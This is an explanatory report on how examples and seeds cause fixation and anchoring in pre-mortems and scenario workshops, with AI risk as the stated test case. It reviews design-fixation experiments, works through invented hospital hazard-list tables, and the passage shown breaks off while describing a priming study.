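# Do examples narrow what people foresee? Fixation and anchoring in pre-mortems and scenario workshops, with AI risk as the test case

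## What are pre-mortems and scenario workshops, and how can an example narrow them?

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. In a scenario workshop, a group builds or works through accounts of how the future might unfold. Both are types of structured imagination exercise, in which people follow set steps to generate possible future failures or harms. Companies run these exercises before launching projects, and emergency planners run them to prepare for disasters. People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) run them because many of the harms that worry them have not happened yet. The usual product is a hazard list, the set of possible harms or failures that the group has identified.

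Most organisers give participants something to start from, such as a background paper, a sample answer or a story about something that went wrong elsewhere. A seed is any example, prompt, list or ready-made scenario that participants receive before or while they generate ideas. It can get a hesitant group talking and show it the sort of answer the organiser wants. It may also draw the group towards a few ideas close to the seed, which matters a good deal when the session is meant to find failures that nobody has thought of.

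### How the exercises work

In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Gary Klein (2007) described the pre-mortem, a method he and his colleagues had devised for project teams. Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Over the next few minutes, everyone silently and independently writes down every reason they can think of. The project manager reads out one reason, and the others take turns reading out a different one until the leader has a complete list. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The false announcement distinguishes the method from an ordinary risk review because team members explain what did go wrong instead of guessing what might. Psychologists use the term prospective hindsight for explaining a future event as if it had already happened.

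Klein's main concern was that people with reservations about a project often keep them to themselves during planning. Imagining that the project has failed makes it safer to voice them. In one session, a team member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm for military planners would take hours to run on certain laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. In a 2023 blog post, Patty McDermott of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, described a class where Klein asked the audience for comments on the agenda and got none. When he asked who had silently questioned it, hands went up. In both cases, people revealed what they already knew or thought. Whether a pre-mortem also helps people think of new failures is a separate question with its own evidence.

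Scenario workshops vary more than pre-mortems. *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* (Andersen and Jæger, 2001) describes the model used by the Danish Board of Technology, a technology-assessment body. The organisers write several scenarios in advance. Over about two days, citizens, policy-makers, business representatives and experts criticise the scenarios, develop their own visions and turn those into an action plan. For a 1992 project on ecological housing, the organisers wrote four short narratives of family life in 2010. In one, a Mr Hansen phones his kitchen to have the freezer pass a ready-made meal to the microwave. Participants could take any elements from these stories and combine them with others. The Danish workshops looked for solutions, but a workshop about risks can follow the same steps. Other workshops are held to produce scenarios. RIVM, the Dutch National Institute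 for Public Health and the Environment, describes one sequence for this. The builders look for driving forces with a checklist of categories (demographic, economic, technological and so on), rank the forces by importance and uncertainty, choose a logic that yields contrasting futures, and then write the narratives.

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a hypothetical emergency. According to *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the scenario in a basic tabletop stays constant while the players work through a list of problems from the facilitator. In a more advanced one, pre-scripted messages change the scenario during play. Because the organisers have already imagined the failure, the players mostly find out how well their plans would cope with it. Secure Community Network, a security organisation for Jewish communities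 in North America, takes this approach in its own tabletop. According to its *What to Expect Guide* (2024), the written material and scenario updates form the basis for discussion, and proposals for action count for more than identifying issues.

The Futures Wheel works outwards from a single trend or event. Jerome Glenn invented it as a graduate student in 1971, as he recounts in *The Futures Wheel* (2021). The leader writes the trend or event in the middle of a sheet and asks the group what goes with it. The answers form a first ring around the centre. The leader then tells the group to forget the centre and name the most likely consequences of each item in the first ring. These form a second ring, and the process usually stops at a third. Bengston's research note for natural-resource planners, also called *The Futures Wheel* (2015), describes a wheel about northern forests whose trees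 will all grow old together. It had five consequences in the first ring, 26 in the second and 122 in the third, including a loss of wildlife tourism. Some versions of the method end with the group scoring every consequence for desirability and likelihood.

### Where the seeds come in

In all four exercises, somebody briefs the participants before they produce any ideas, and whoever writes the briefing influences what they have in mind. Bengston advised that the leaders of the exercise prepare a page or less of bullet points on the change and its key assumptions beforehand. A pre-mortem team usually hears about the plan from the people who made it, so the team can probably most easily imagine failures in the parts those people describe at length.

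Reading material can give participants more than a briefing does, because it may include complete scenarios. The Danish participants began with four. Reports from the first round of workshops were then used in a second round in the local communities, so an idea that caught on early could influence the result again. Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, warns that people in scenario workshops can focus too much on one aspect of a subject, such as technology, and neglect its social, economic and political aspects. The group may contribute to this as much as the scenarios do.

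Facilitators often explain the task by showing one finished answer, but this can reduce the number of ideas people produce. *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments* (2017) describes an experiment in which 55 first-year engineering students at the University of Cambridge had ten minutes to think of ways to keep people from needing a series of bicycles as they grow. The researchers gave 27 of them a sketch of a modular bicycle, introduced only as an example of how to present ideas. These students produced an average of 1.48 ideas each, compared with 2.39 among the 28 who saw no sketch.

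A risk list on the wall, whether a register from an earlier project or one the group writes as it goes, affects people while they are still thinking. McDermott recommended putting all the answers on one list that everyone can see and accepting only new and different ones. This discourages repetition, but a new answer can still closely resemble the one above it. Klein's order of steps gives some protection because people write down their own reasons before they hear anyone else's. Bengston's Futures Wheel has no such step. Participants speak in turn, watch the diagram grow and build on one another's ideas.

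The facilitator's first prompt can shape a group's answers even when it contains no example. Glenn's leader asks what *necessarily* goes with the event, whereas Bengston's facilitator asks what might happen next and welcomes remote possibilities, and a group could reasonably answer these differently. SessionLab's *Futures Wheel*, a page in a commercial library of workshop methods, says that many groups will get stuck on the first ring and tells facilitators to have examples ready. Bengston noted that leaders sometimes fill in the first ring themselves, to save time and to cover the key dimensions. A complete wheel has about five second-ring items for each first-ring item, and five third-ring items for each of those, so each first-ring item leads to about thirty others. If the leaders overlook a first-ring item, the group will probably miss most of those thirty as well.

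Participants can narrow a session on their own, as Glenn found with his original wheel. He observed that economists would name economic consequences and put less stress on technological, cultural or environmental ones. His second version, which trainers have used since the late 1970s, therefore requires the group to consider consequences in each of several domains that the organisers choose in advance. The list of domains is also a seed, but it gives participants headings to fill in, and Glenn introduced it to broaden the results.

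### Fixation and anchoring

Fixation is unintended adherence to a limited set of ideas, often those in an example the person has just seen. The term comes from design research, where David Jansson and Steven Smith first used it in 1991 for student designers who repeated features of the pictures in front of them. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) offers a broader definition that would cover Glenn's economists: a designer is fixated if an unconscious bias from earlier experience, knowledge or assumptions restricts the range of possibilities they explore.

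Crilly and Cardoso also pointed out that experimenters detect fixation by counting the features participants repeat from the example, often without checking whether the repetition was unintended. Deliberate copying therefore produces the same score. Repetition is not always a fault, since a narrow and deep search can save time, and in some industries a proven feature is safer than a new one. Similarly, a real danger belongs on a list of hazards even if it came from the example. The harm comes from missing other dangers that participants would have thought of without the example.

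Anchoring happens when a starting value or account pulls a later judgement, such as an estimate of likelihood, towards it. Suppose a facilitator opens with the story of a hospital whose computers were down for three weeks after a cyberattack. If the participants then list little except attacks and outages, they are fixated. If they estimate that a typical outage lasts two or three weeks, when they would otherwise have said two or three days, they are anchored. A group can do either without the other, producing a narrow list with sensible estimates or a wide-ranging list with badly skewed ones.

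The exercises differ in how much room they leave for anchoring. Klein's pre-mortem involves no estimates, and the Danish organisers tell participants not to judge which scenario is more probable. In a Futures Wheel, the risk of anchoring is greatest in the scoring round at the end, but some facilitators have participants judge plausibility earlier. Under the "rule of unanimity", a variant Glenn described, the group enters a consequence on the wheel only if everybody finds it plausible. A story that made one kind of failure seem typical could then shorten the list of consequences as well as distort the scores.

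### Measuring a list of ideas

To tell whether a seed has narrowed a session, researchers need a way to compare lists of hazards. *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness* (Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith, 2003) proposes four measures for engineering design, which also work for hazards with small changes.

Fluency, which Shah and colleagues called quantity, is the number of ideas. More ideas give a better chance of a good one, but the count can mislead. In the Cambridge experiment, students who saw a sketch produced 1.48 ideas on average, against 2.39 for those who didn't. They also wrote only 2% of their ideas in words alone, on average, against 43% for the others. Drawing takes time, so part of the drop in fluency may reflect extra work on each idea.

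Variety is the number of different categories the ideas fall into. Shah and colleagues arranged ideas in a tree and gave ten points for each branch that rests on a different physical principle, but only one for a branch that differs in some detail. In their study, a student who used a new principle for each golf ball collecting machine scored higher than one whose designs were all some form of shovel on wheels.

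Novelty is how rare an idea is within a collection. If *T* is the number of ideas in the collection and *C* the number that share a given solution, the score is

novelty = 10 × (*T* − *C*) / *T*.

In a contest with 46 air-powered devices, 34 travelled on the ground, so that choice scores 2.6. Two travelled on water, which scores 9.6.

Engineers judge an idea's quality by its feasibility and how closely it meets the specification. A hazard has no specification, so its quality is better judged by whether it is plausible and specific enough to act on. McDermott asks for this when she tells participants to go beyond answers such as budget, time or management. Experiments with examples add a fifth measure, conformity, the share of a person's ideas that contain features of the examples.

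An invented case shows how the measures can give different results. Two groups, A and B, consider a hospital's plan to introduce software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Beforehand, only Group B hears the story of the cyberattack.

| Category of hazard | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| System outage | 2 | 5 |
| Cyberattack | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong ranking of patients | 2 | 2 |
| Staff trust the ranking too much | 2 | 1 |
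| Faulty data from other departments | 2 | 0 |
| Patients learn how to jump the queue | 1 | 0 |
| Supplier withdraws support | 1 | 0 |
| Dispute over legal responsibility | 1 | 0 |
| **Hazards (fluency)** | **12** | **12** |
| **Categories (variety)** | **8** | **4** |

The two groups have equal fluency, but Group B has half the variety, which an organiser who only counted entries would miss. If any mention of an attack or an outage counts as a feature of the story, conformity in Group B is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Group A scores 25% without having heard the story, because people think of attacks and outages anyway, so only the 50-point gap between the groups can count as an effect of the seed. With only two groups, even that gap would be weak evidence, since groups differ for many reasons. Across the pooled 24 hazards, an outage scores 7.1 for novelty and the supplier's withdrawal scores 9.6.

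The variety figures also depend on who draws up the categories. If outages and cyberattacks counted as one category, Group A would have seven categories and Group B three. When measuring novelty, Shah and colleagues preferred to define what counts as usual before analysing any data, to avoid bias. It makes sense to define hazard categories in advance too.

Variety matters most when the aim is to find unforeseen failures. A designer needs only one good solution, so a narrow search is enough if it finds one, but a group looking for hazards has to worry about the ones it misses. Group B's five outages may well share a single remedy, such as a paper procedure for when the screens go dark, in which case the fifth entry adds little protection. An entry about faulty data would have alerted the hospital to a kind of failure for which it might have had no remedy. The omission is more serious if the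 list feeds into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writers of a safety case commonly take the known hazards one at a time and show how the design or the operators control each one. If nobody listed faulty data, the safety case won't show that the hospital can cope with it, and a reader may not notice the gap.

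## What happens when people see an example before generating ideas?

Researchers can test whether an example makes people overlook things by giving everyone the same open-ended task, showing the example to only some of them, chosen at random, and comparing what the two groups produce. Psychologists and engineers have run many such experiments since 1991. Almost all the tasks involve inventing something, usually a product, rather than looking for hazards, but the results still show in some detail how an example affects the ideas that follow it.

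### Examples with deliberate faults

In their 1991 study of fixation, Jansson and Smith asked engineering students to work alone on design problems such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Some students also received a picture of an existing solution. Crilly and Cardoso explain that the pictures had deliberately problematic features, such as ones that contradicted the brief. Students who saw a picture tended to repeat its main features anyway, even when the instructions told them to avoid particular ones. Jansson and Smith took the repetition to be inadvertent, because few people would knowingly copy a fault.

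The examples also affected what the students left out. The measuring cup in the picture had no overflow device, an important feature for blind users. *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993) reports that people who had seen the picture tended to omit the device too. Of the design results, this is the closest parallel to an incomplete hazard list. An organiser who opens a session with the story of a past failure also chooses, perhaps without noticing, which failures the story leaves out.

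Professional engineers also conformed to the examples. The groups seem to have been small. 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), a reader's outline of the paper on a Chinese mind-mapping site, lists 31 students in the measuring-cup experiment, 16 of whom saw the example, and 13 professional engineers from one company in Texas. If these second-hand figures are right, chance could easily have affected any single comparison.

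### Toys and creatures

A cup has to hold liquid, so someone who has seen one workable cup may struggle to think of another. Smith and colleagues removed that difficulty by choosing tasks with no practical requirements. In one, students imagined working for a toy company that needed new toys. In the other, they designed creatures for an uninhabited planet just like Earth. Smith and colleagues gave them 20 minutes for each task and asked for as many new and different ideas as possible, excluding anything that already existed.

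In Experiment 1, 94 psychology students designed toys and creatures. Just before each task, 50 of them looked at three sample designs for 90 seconds while the other 44 waited. The samples for each task shared three features. Every toy had a ball, involved a lot of physical activity and used electronics, and every creature had four legs, antennae and a tail. The researchers then took the samples away, and the students drew and labelled their own designs. For each student, the researchers calculated the proportion of designs with each feature and averaged the three proportions into a conformity score.

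| | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Toys per student** | 2.82 | 2.90 |
| Ball | .11 | .31 |
| Physical activity | .23 | .39 |
| Electronics | .30 | .35 |
| **Overall conformity, toys** | **.22** | **.35** |
| **Creatures per student** | 2.95 | 3.08 |
| Antennae | .05 | .17 |
| Tail | .15 | .37 |
| Four legs | .14 | .19 |
| **Overall conformity, creatures** | **.11** | **.24** |

Both groups produced about three designs per task, so the examples did not reduce fluency. Conformity rose by 13 percentage points in each task, about 0.6 standard deviations for toys and 0.7 for creatures. The increases for electronics and four legs were too small to be statistically significant on their own. The examples had only a partial influence, since even the most common feature, physical activity, appeared in only 39% of the toys designed by students who had seen the samples. Smith and colleagues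 counted shared features rather than different kinds of design, and creatures that all have tails can still differ in every other way, so the experiment does not directly show that variety fell.

In Experiment 2, the researchers tested 91 students to see whether the effect wears off. Students in the example condition saw the samples for both toys and creatures before the first task, so they began the second task 23 minutes after seeing its samples. For toys, conformity was 31% when these students started straight away and 32% after the delay, compared with 21% and 16% for students who saw no samples. For creatures, it fell from 42% to 26% with samples and from 19% to 10% without them. Smith and colleagues concluded that most of the fall came from the order of the tasks. The gap between the groups for creatures shrank from 23 points to 16, as it would if the influence were fading, but this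 change was well within the range of chance. The comparison conditions had only 11 and 14 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest decline. The results apply to a workshop where people hear a story and start work after a coffee break, but provide little evidence about one where they read a background paper a week earlier.

The students might have copied because they thought the researchers wanted them to. In Experiment 3, Smith and colleagues split 80 students into four equal groups and asked them all to design creatures. One group saw no samples, and another saw the samples without comment. A third heard that the samples were some of the best ideas so far and that similar ones would be preferable. The fourth heard that such examples restrict creativity and that their ideas should be as different as possible.

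Conformity was 16% among students who saw no samples, 25% among those who only saw samples, 33% among those also asked to be different and 44% among those also asked to be similar. The researchers concluded that the conformity was unintentional. If students had been copying on purpose, asking them to copy should have made little difference and asking them not to should have removed the effect, but neither happened.

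In Experiment 3, the comparison that repeats the earlier experiments, 16% against 25%, was only marginally significant, with a reported p-value between .05 and .10. That range fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .12. The gap between 16% and 33% was much clearer. Students who tried to be different conformed more than students who received no instruction, but that difference could be due to chance, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that a warning increases conformity.

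### Do experts notice?

In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design Faculty*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010) tested people who should be much harder to mislead with an example than students, because they have more experience. The participants were attending a 2008 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, on the cognitive side of engineering design. Most were academics who taught or studied design, and 79% had worked as consultants to industry. The analysis covers 31 of the 34 participants, because three had briefly seen the wrong materials.

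The participants had 45 minutes to think of ways to shell peanuts quickly without electricity in places such as Haiti and West Africa, with a prize for the most solutions. Nine people received only the problem. Twelve also saw a drawing of a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells but did not separate them from the nuts. The press was complicated, expensive for the setting and likely to damage the peanuts, and all the participants had the training to see these flaws. Ten people saw the same drawing along with "defixation" material meant to counteract it: a short description of what the device must do, some analogies, a list of energy sources and a rough calculation. Earlier researchers had reduced fixation by describing an example's faults to participants. Linsey and colleagues tested whether extra ways of thinking about the problem would also reduce it.

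People who saw only the drawing produced fewer ideas than people who saw nothing. The standard test for differences among the three groups gave p = .04, but a test better suited to the uneven data gave p = .06. The drawing contained eight ideas, such as the press and the petrol engine, and people who saw it used a larger share of the eight than people who saw nothing (p = .02). They also repeated those ideas more often and chose petrol engines for a larger share of their designs. Some of the repetition would have happened anyway, since parts of the machine were reasonable and people without the drawing thought of them too, but this explains the petrol engines less well.

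The defixation material appeared to help. People who received it used fewer of the example's ideas and fewer petrol engines than people given only the drawing, though both comparisons had p-values of about .08. They also produced more ideas on average, but fewer than people who had seen no example. Linsey and colleagues could not tell which part of the material was responsible.

The results on energy sources are weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. Linsey and colleagues counted how many of 16 types, such as wind, animals or fire, each person used, and reported that the drawing reduced the number. But the difference among the three groups was not significant (p = .19), and the only pair that came close to significance was the group with the drawing alone and the group with the defixation material (p = .09). That material included a list of energy sources, so some participants may have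 taken their extra sources from it. They would then still have been following what they were shown, but with more varied examples.

Afterwards, the researchers asked both groups that had seen the drawing whether it had influenced them, and both said yes. People who had seen only the drawing tended to think the influence had been positive, although they had produced the fewest ideas. Those with the extra material were unsure, but the difference between the groups' answers was not significant. They mildly agreed that the extra material had helped, with an average rating of 2.7 on a scale where 1 meant strong agreement and 4 was neutral. Linsey and colleagues had expected design specialists to judge these effects better than most people. If they can't, a feedback form at the end of a workshop is unlikely to reveal that the opening example narrowed the discussion.

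### Narrower lists with rarer ideas

In *Fixation or inspiration?*, a meta-analysis of 43 design studies, Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) found that examples led people to produce more ideas related to the example and fewer categories of idea, which supports the worry about narrowing. But the ideas were also more novel, and the more people copied from the example, the better their ideas were. Both benefits were greater when people saw fewer examples and when the examples were less common.

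A person's ideas can become both narrower and more novel, because variety depends on how much the ideas differ from one another and novelty depends on how much they differ from other people's. Someone who lists five unusual failures of the same kind scores low on variety and high on novelty.

Suppose the hospital from earlier, with its software for ranking emergency patients, has already run sessions without any seed, and they produced 100 hazards. There were 25 outages (7.5), 20 cyberattacks (8.0), 20 wrong rankings (8.0), 15 cases of staff trusting the ranking too much (8.5), 15 of faulty data (8.5) and 5 of trouble with the supplier (9.5), where the number in parentheses is the novelty score by the formula that Shah and colleagues used. Three new participants now list five hazards each. One has heard no story, one has heard about a cyberattack, and one has heard about a supplier that went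 bankrupt.

| Category of hazard | No story | Cyberattack story | Supplier story |
|---|---|---|---|
| System outage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyberattack | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong ranking of patients | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Staff trust the ranking too much | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty data from other departments | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trouble with the supplier | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Categories (variety)** | **5** | **3** | **3** |
| **Average novelty** | **8.1** | **7.9** | **8.8** |

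Both stories reduce variety by the same amount. The supplier story raises novelty because it leads the participant to a part of the problem that few people think of unaided. The cyberattack story leads to ideas most people would have had anyway, so the participant loses variety without gaining novelty. Linsey and colleagues also cite evidence that seeing common solutions reduces the number of ideas more than seeing unusual ones does.

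To explain their result, Sio and colleagues similarly suggest that a single uncommon example may encourage people to search one remote part of the problem in depth instead of moving between parts. Crilly and Cardoso describe how more creative ideas could emerge once a designer has worked through and discarded the obvious ones in a small area. Several examples may discourage this deep search by giving people more places to look. A single example would then be better for novelty, but not necessarily for variety.

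An example may help a group less than it helps each member. If ten people hear the supplier story and all respond like the participant in the table, they will produce 50 hazards in only three categories. Their 30 supplier hazards are rare compared with ideas from the earlier sessions, but they are the most common type in the room and score only 4.0 against the other ideas there. A researcher could therefore report that the same story raised novelty or lowered it, depending on which collection they used for comparison.

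Copying is probably linked to quality partly because the examples were of working products. A designer who borrows from a product that works is likely to end up with something that works. The link is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that copying improved anyone's design. People who understood the example well may have copied more of it and also designed better products. In a workshop on failures, a hazard borrowed from a real accident will seem plausible because it has happened before, but the organisers already know about it.

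### Would people have had the ideas anyway?

Some of the apparent narrowing may come from how ideas are counted. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, point out that people usually think of the most common solutions first. If the examples already contain those solutions, participants who see them can't offer them as new ideas and have to think of less common ones, while people without examples get credit for the common ones. Perttula and Liikkanen call this the sampling probability effect. It could make an exposed group look less diverse even if the examples had no influence on anybody's thinking.

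Researchers asked 16 mechanical engineering students in Helsinki to design devices that would water house plants while the owner was away. Half of the students could see four different examples throughout the 20-minute task and were told not to copy them. The researchers recorded all of the students thinking aloud. They divided each device into four functions, such as holding the water and regulating the flow, and sorted the solutions for each function into categories.

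Students who saw examples produced 9.4 ideas on average, and students who did not produced 8.8. The two groups covered 12.9 and 13.0 categories respectively, and they used the categories found in the examples about equally often. The only significant difference was in the number of new categories, which was 6.0 for students with examples and 13.0 for those without. Perttula and Liikkanen concluded that the examples had already covered part of the available range, and that the students had not unconsciously conformed to them.

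The gap between 6 and 13 depends on how the researchers counted. They defined new categories as those that did not overlap with the examples, yet students who saw no examples have the same score for new categories as for all categories, to two decimal places. The researchers must have subtracted the examples' categories from one group's score but not the other's. Both groups used those categories about equally often, so subtracting them from both would probably have removed most of the gap. On that reading, the study offers little evidence of narrowing of any kind, though with eight students in each group it could have missed a moderate effect.

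This matters for hazard lists because the organiser can choose what to count. Suppose a facilitator mentions outages and cyberattacks, and the group leaves them out because they have already been mentioned. The group's own list will look narrow, but the final version will still include both hazards if the facilitator adds them. The important question is whether the group still finds the other hazards, which Perttula and Liikkanen did not measure separately.

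The sampling probability effect also can't explain the main results of the other experiments. Researchers who find conformity have compared how often people use a feature after seeing it with how often people think of it unprompted. In the first experiment by Smith and colleagues, students without samples put antennae on 5% of their creatures, and students with samples put them on 17%. If the samples had merely used up an obvious idea, antennae should have become rarer. Copied faults are even harder to explain this way, because a feature that contradicts the brief shouldn't be among the first things people think of.

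Perttula and Liikkanen offered several reasons why their students conformed less than participants in earlier experiments. Their students saw four different examples instead of one and were told not to reproduce them. They also came up with eight or nine ideas instead of three or four, and fixation may be strongest at the beginning. The four examples may matter most. Perttula and Liikkanen argued that two or more dissimilar examples should make fixation fairly easy to avoid, because they present different models of the problem. Sio and colleagues found that fewer examples brought greater gains in novelty and quality. Both could be right, since an organiser who wants wide coverage may need a different number of examples from one who wants a single original idea.

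The recordings also showed some benefits from the examples. In 13 cases, a student referred to an example just before coming up with a solution from a new category. These were about a quarter of the 47 additional solutions that the students with examples produced.

### Small samples and scoring choices

Most of the evidence comes from small groups of students. Linsey and colleagues had between 9 and 12 people in each group, and one person repeated the example's ideas 43 times while another did so once, so a few unusual participants can change an average. The meta-analysis partly addresses this problem by combining 43 studies, and the 1993 experiments found conformity in samples of more than 90. But combining studies does not remove weaknesses that they share. *Inspiration and fixation* (Vasconcelos and Crilly, 2016) reviewed 25 experiments with a similar basic design and found that researchers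 had varied 14 factors and that methods and results differed greatly. The experiments are also harder to compare because the example often comes with instructions on how to treat it, as *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies* (Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly) points out.

A different complaint is that many of the tasks have no right answer. A student who draws a creature with a tail has not made a mistake. Smith and colleagues accepted that conforming to earlier experience is often useful, but replied that the task was to produce new and different ideas, and that by this standard conformity was a failure. A better reply comes from tasks where some answers are worse than others. Leaving the overflow device off a measuring cup makes it harder for a blind person to use, and a petrol-powered press is a poor choice for a village that can't afford to run it.

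The Cambridge bicycle experiment also showed that idea counts should be treated with some caution. Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly (2016), in *Fluency Results in Design Fixation Experiments*, suggest that a detailed example prompts people to work in similar detail, which could lower the totals in any experiment that counts sketches. This objection is weaker for the peanut-sheller results, because Linsey and colleagues counted anything that performed at least one function of the device, so a participant who drew one elaborate machine could score several ideas. Counts of shared features are less sensitive to drawing time, and the 1993 experiments found conformity without any drop in the number of ideas.

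### From inventing products to imagining failures

The strongest reason to expect a similar effect in a hazard workshop is that conformity does not seem to depend on the subject. It appeared with cups, toys, imaginary animals and peanut shellers, among psychology students and engineering professors. If a facilitator tells the story of a cyberattack, the group would probably name more attacks than it otherwise would. This is an inference, because none of the participants in these experiments had to say what could go wrong with a plan. Crilly and Cardoso list it as an open question whether fixation differs between work that focuses on risks and work that focuses on opportunities.

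The effect could be weaker for failures because members of a project team often have specific worries before the session begins, whereas students have no prior opinions about the animals on another planet. The person in Klein's pre-mortem who knew that the algorithm would run too slowly on field laptops would probably have remembered this whatever story the leader had told, and may only have needed permission to say it.

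Other differences could make the effect stronger in a pre-mortem. Designers in the experiments had to come up with something new, whereas a pre-mortem asks for believable reasons for failure. Participants may deliberately follow a story about a real failure because it is an obvious guide to what counts as believable. A pre-mortem also gives people only a few minutes to write, so if Perttula and Liikkanen are right that fixation is strongest at the start, many teams will stop before it has faded.

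The people in these experiments also worked alone, usually for less than an hour. In most workshops people talk to each other, and colleagues might correct one another's blind spots or all follow the same example. Crilly and Cardoso note that fixation experiments usually leave out teamwork, deadlines and other parts of professional life. Some evidence from outside the laboratory concerns AI tools, which can supply examples on a much larger scale. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* describes a meta-analysis that included essays and artworks from before and after such tools became common. The researchers found a small but significant fall in the diversity of ideas and compared it to fixation. The essays and artworks were not made for an experiment, but they are not hazard lists either.

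The loss of variety applies to hazards more readily than the gains in novelty do, because a hazard list needs more than one excellent idea. A team that follows the supplier story may find a contract clause that nobody thought to check, but if it spends the whole session on suppliers, it will still miss the faulty data.

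## Why do examples narrow the search, and does a warning help?

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why people stay close to an example. The example may make other ideas harder to recall, or people may reuse its ideas without realising where they came from. People may also take the example as a sign of what the organiser wants, or follow it because that takes less effort than starting afresh.

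These explanations lead to different predictions about warnings. An instruction not to copy should stop people if they copy to please the organiser, but it won't bring other ideas back if the example has made them harder to recall. Several of the explanations could be true at once, and almost all the evidence comes from what people write and draw. Downie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Learning Preferences Predict Fixation to Pictorial Examples in Design Problem Solving?*, note that very little research has examined what happens in the brain when people fixate on pictures.

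### Competition in memory

Memory research suggests that someone trying to name as many African countries as possible will recall fewer of the others if five are already on the page. In experiments on part-list cuing, people who receive some items from a list recall fewer of the remaining items than people who receive none. This happens both with lists they have just studied and with general knowledge. A common explanation is that seeing an item strengthens it in memory, so it keeps coming to mind and gets in the way of the rest.

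A toy model shows how this could affect a hazard list. Suppose a person can think of ten hazards, each with a strength of 1, and that hazards come to mind at random in proportion to their strength. The facilitator then shows three of them, which raises their strength to 4 each and the total strength from 10 to 3 × 4 + 7 = 19. The chance that the next hazard to come to mind is one of the seven unshown ones falls from 7/10 to 7/19, or about 37%. The numbers are only illustrative.

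The same hazard can come to mind more than once, so the list grows more slowly as the person goes on. After *n* draws, the person will on average have found 7 × (1 − (9/10)ⁿ) of the seven hazards if given no examples, and 7 × (1 − (18/19)ⁿ) if given examples. In the table below, the full list for a person given examples includes the facilitator's three hazards.

| Draws | Unshown hazards found, no examples | Unshown hazards found, three examples | Full list, no examples | Full list, three examples |
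|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 7.6 |

A person who has seen the examples needs about twice as many draws to find the same number of unshown hazards. After five draws, the full list is still longer with examples because it includes the three hazards the facilitator contributed. The two lists are about equal after seven draws, and after that the list made without examples is longer. If real groups behave at all like this, examples do the least damage in a short session with people who would have come up with little anyway, and more in a session long enough to get past the obvious hazards.

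The model doesn't include the possibility that one hazard can remind people of another. A story about a computer outage may remind a nurse that the backup generator failed last winter. A hazard group also has to work out failures that nobody has experienced, whereas part-list cuing concerns items people already know.

Word-completion experiments give more direct evidence that an unwanted item can block a wanted one. Marsh, Ward and Landau (1999), in *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task*, describe seven experiments by Smith and Tindell in which people read words such as "allergy" and later tried to complete fragments of similar words such as "analogy". They failed far more often than people who had not read the similar words. Such blocking need not reduce the number of ideas, because a person who keeps returning to the same few hazards can still list many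 variations on them. That would fit the toy and creature experiments, in which Smith and colleagues found that people conformed to the examples but produced no fewer ideas.

### Losing track of where an idea came from

Competition explains why ideas from an example come to mind, but not why people often write them down even when asked not to. The main experiments by Marsh and colleagues, with 332 participants in all, help to explain this. In the first three, the researchers told participants that a computer program was inventing replacements for everyday words. Participants saw six invented words for each category of things, and the words followed hidden rules. All the words for fruit, for example, had one syllable and three letters and ended in *d*. Participants then invented words for other members of each category, with instructions not to copy any aspect of the examples.

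In the first experiment, people whose examples followed consistent rules invented words that matched those rules 37% of the time on average, compared with 16% for people who had seen no examples and 18% for people whose examples followed no consistent rule. When participants in the second experiment saw all six categories before inventing anything, the gap shrank to 21% versus 17% but remained statistically significant. The influence faded quickly, at least for meaningless material, but a memorable accident might stay with people for longer.

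The third experiment tested whether people conform because they forget what to avoid. Marsh and colleagues left the examples on the screen for 21 participants while they worked and hid them from another 23. Those who could see the examples later recalled more of the rules, 53% against 43%, but they conformed about as much, 29% against 28%. The researchers concluded that people absorbed in inventing something do not check where its parts came from, even when they have the information they need to check.

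That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than it may seem. Even the better-informed participants could state only about half the rules, and the researchers did not report whether individuals broke the rules they could state. Some participants may have copied a pattern they had never noticed. With so few people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from keeping the examples in view.

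An earlier experiment that Marsh and colleagues describe is more convincing. Small groups suggested ways to improve their university and to reduce traffic accidents. A week later, the researchers asked each person separately for four new ideas on each topic that nobody had offered in the first session. About 20% of these "new" ideas were repeats. Participants then saw the old ideas mixed with unfamiliar ones and had to say whether each was their own, someone else's or new. The plagiarism rate on this test ranged from less than 1% to the low single digits. Participants could recognize an old idea when asked about it, but often failed to do so while trying to think of a new one. Stricter instructions reduced the repetition but did not eliminate it.

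Unwitting repetition can also make a hazard list look better supported than it is. If three team members have read the same incident report, each may later propose the same failure and believe it was their own idea. An organiser who treats their agreement as three independent judgements counts the same report three times.

### Examples can pass on a theme

People can follow an example without repeating anything in it. In *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task* (Marsh, Bink and Hicks, 1999), students designed creatures for another planet. The researchers showed some of them three example creatures, all with fangs, spikes and weapons, and told them not to copy any aspect of these. They then checked the students' designs for those features and for horns, claws and protective coverings such as armour, which fit the theme of hostility but did not appear in the examples.

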